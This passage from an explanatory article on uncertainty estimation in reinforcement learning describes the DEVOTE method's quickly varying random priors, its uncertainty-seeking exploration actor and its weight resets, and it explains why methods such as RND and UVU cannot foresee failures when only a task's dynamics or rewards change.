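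The choice of prior matters too. In a simple curve-fitting problem, the researchers trained networks on several clusters of points. Both an ordinary ensemble and networks with a standard random prior became too certain in the gaps between the clusters. A standard random network can be almost a straight line over the whole range, so learning to cancel it at two clusters also cancels it between them. A robot trained at two speeds could become overconfident at a speed in between for the same reason.

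DEVOTE uses priors that vary more quickly. The correlation between a prior's outputs for two inputs at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is an adjustable length. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and only 0.01 at a distance of 3, so data at one input have almost no effect on the prior three units away. With these priors, uncertainty in the curve-fitting problem grew with distance from the data. This works only if distance reflects similarity. Two camera images can differ in thousands of pixels and still show the same scene, and the researchers acknowledge that their priors may be too simple for such inputs.

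### Using uncertainty to prevent failures

An agent that is still training can respond to uncertainty by collecting the missing data. DEVOTE has one actor that maximises the base Q-value and another that also seeks out uncertainty, and only the second collects data.

For exploration, DEVOTE changes the residual network to learn the sum of the remainders' absolute values. Ignoring discounting, remainders of +3 and −3 at two later steps would add up to 6 instead of 0. The researchers found that this version explored better than the one that kept the signs. However, the sum now measures how much novelty the agent can reach and no longer gives the spread of possible Q-values, so it may be less suitable for predicting errors.

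In three tests without task rewards, the researchers measured the share of possible states each agent visited. DEVOTE explored more than every other method in a spiral maze and with a running robot, and it matched the best method on DeepSea, the grid where only a long run of correct moves leads to the reward. RND helped on DeepSea and with the running robot but failed in the maze. DEVOTE also had the highest returns on two tasks with rewards, one where a four-legged robot had to get around a wall and one where a robot had to pick up an object and place it at a target.

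Continued exploration also depended on the networks' ability to keep learning, because uncertainty falls in the states the agent visits and the actor then has to head elsewhere. In a U-shaped maze, more of the network's units became inactive over time, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new states. DEVOTE counters this by regularly moving the weights of the residual network and the exploring actor partway towards new random values. The base network keeps its weights, so the agent doesn't lose what it has learned about the task.

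Wider exploration should leave an agent with fewer gaps in its data, and so with fewer tasks like GoToDoor's north and east doors. The DEVOTE tests don't measure this, because the agents performed in the same environments they had explored, with the same dynamics and reward scheme.

### Tasks that really are new

When a new task differs only in its dynamics, no measure based on old data can predict failure from a starting state that looks familiar. The thermostat that moves from a house to an office block may start at the same temperature and setting, so RND and UVU can detect the change only once the temperature begins to move in unfamiliar ways. The thermostat is already installed by then, so the warning may come early enough to switch it off but can't inform the decision to install it.

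UVU can detect a new reward scheme from the start if the task code describes it. Suppose GoToDoor gained a seventh colour with its own input, which was always zero during training. Training would never have adjusted the weights attached to that input, so UVU's learner would probably differ from the random network when the new colour appeared. The uncertainty would then be high, as it should be. But if the colours stayed the same and the agent began to lose a point for opening the correct door, UVU's uncertainty would not rise.

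An agent in that position has to learn about the reward from experience. Rupf and colleagues developed a method that infers reward weights for agents with many ready-made policies. They prove a limit on how much reward a well-trained agent loses while it learns an unseen reward function. The limit covers reward lost during learning, whereas the GoToDoor agents had to choose before they had tried anything.
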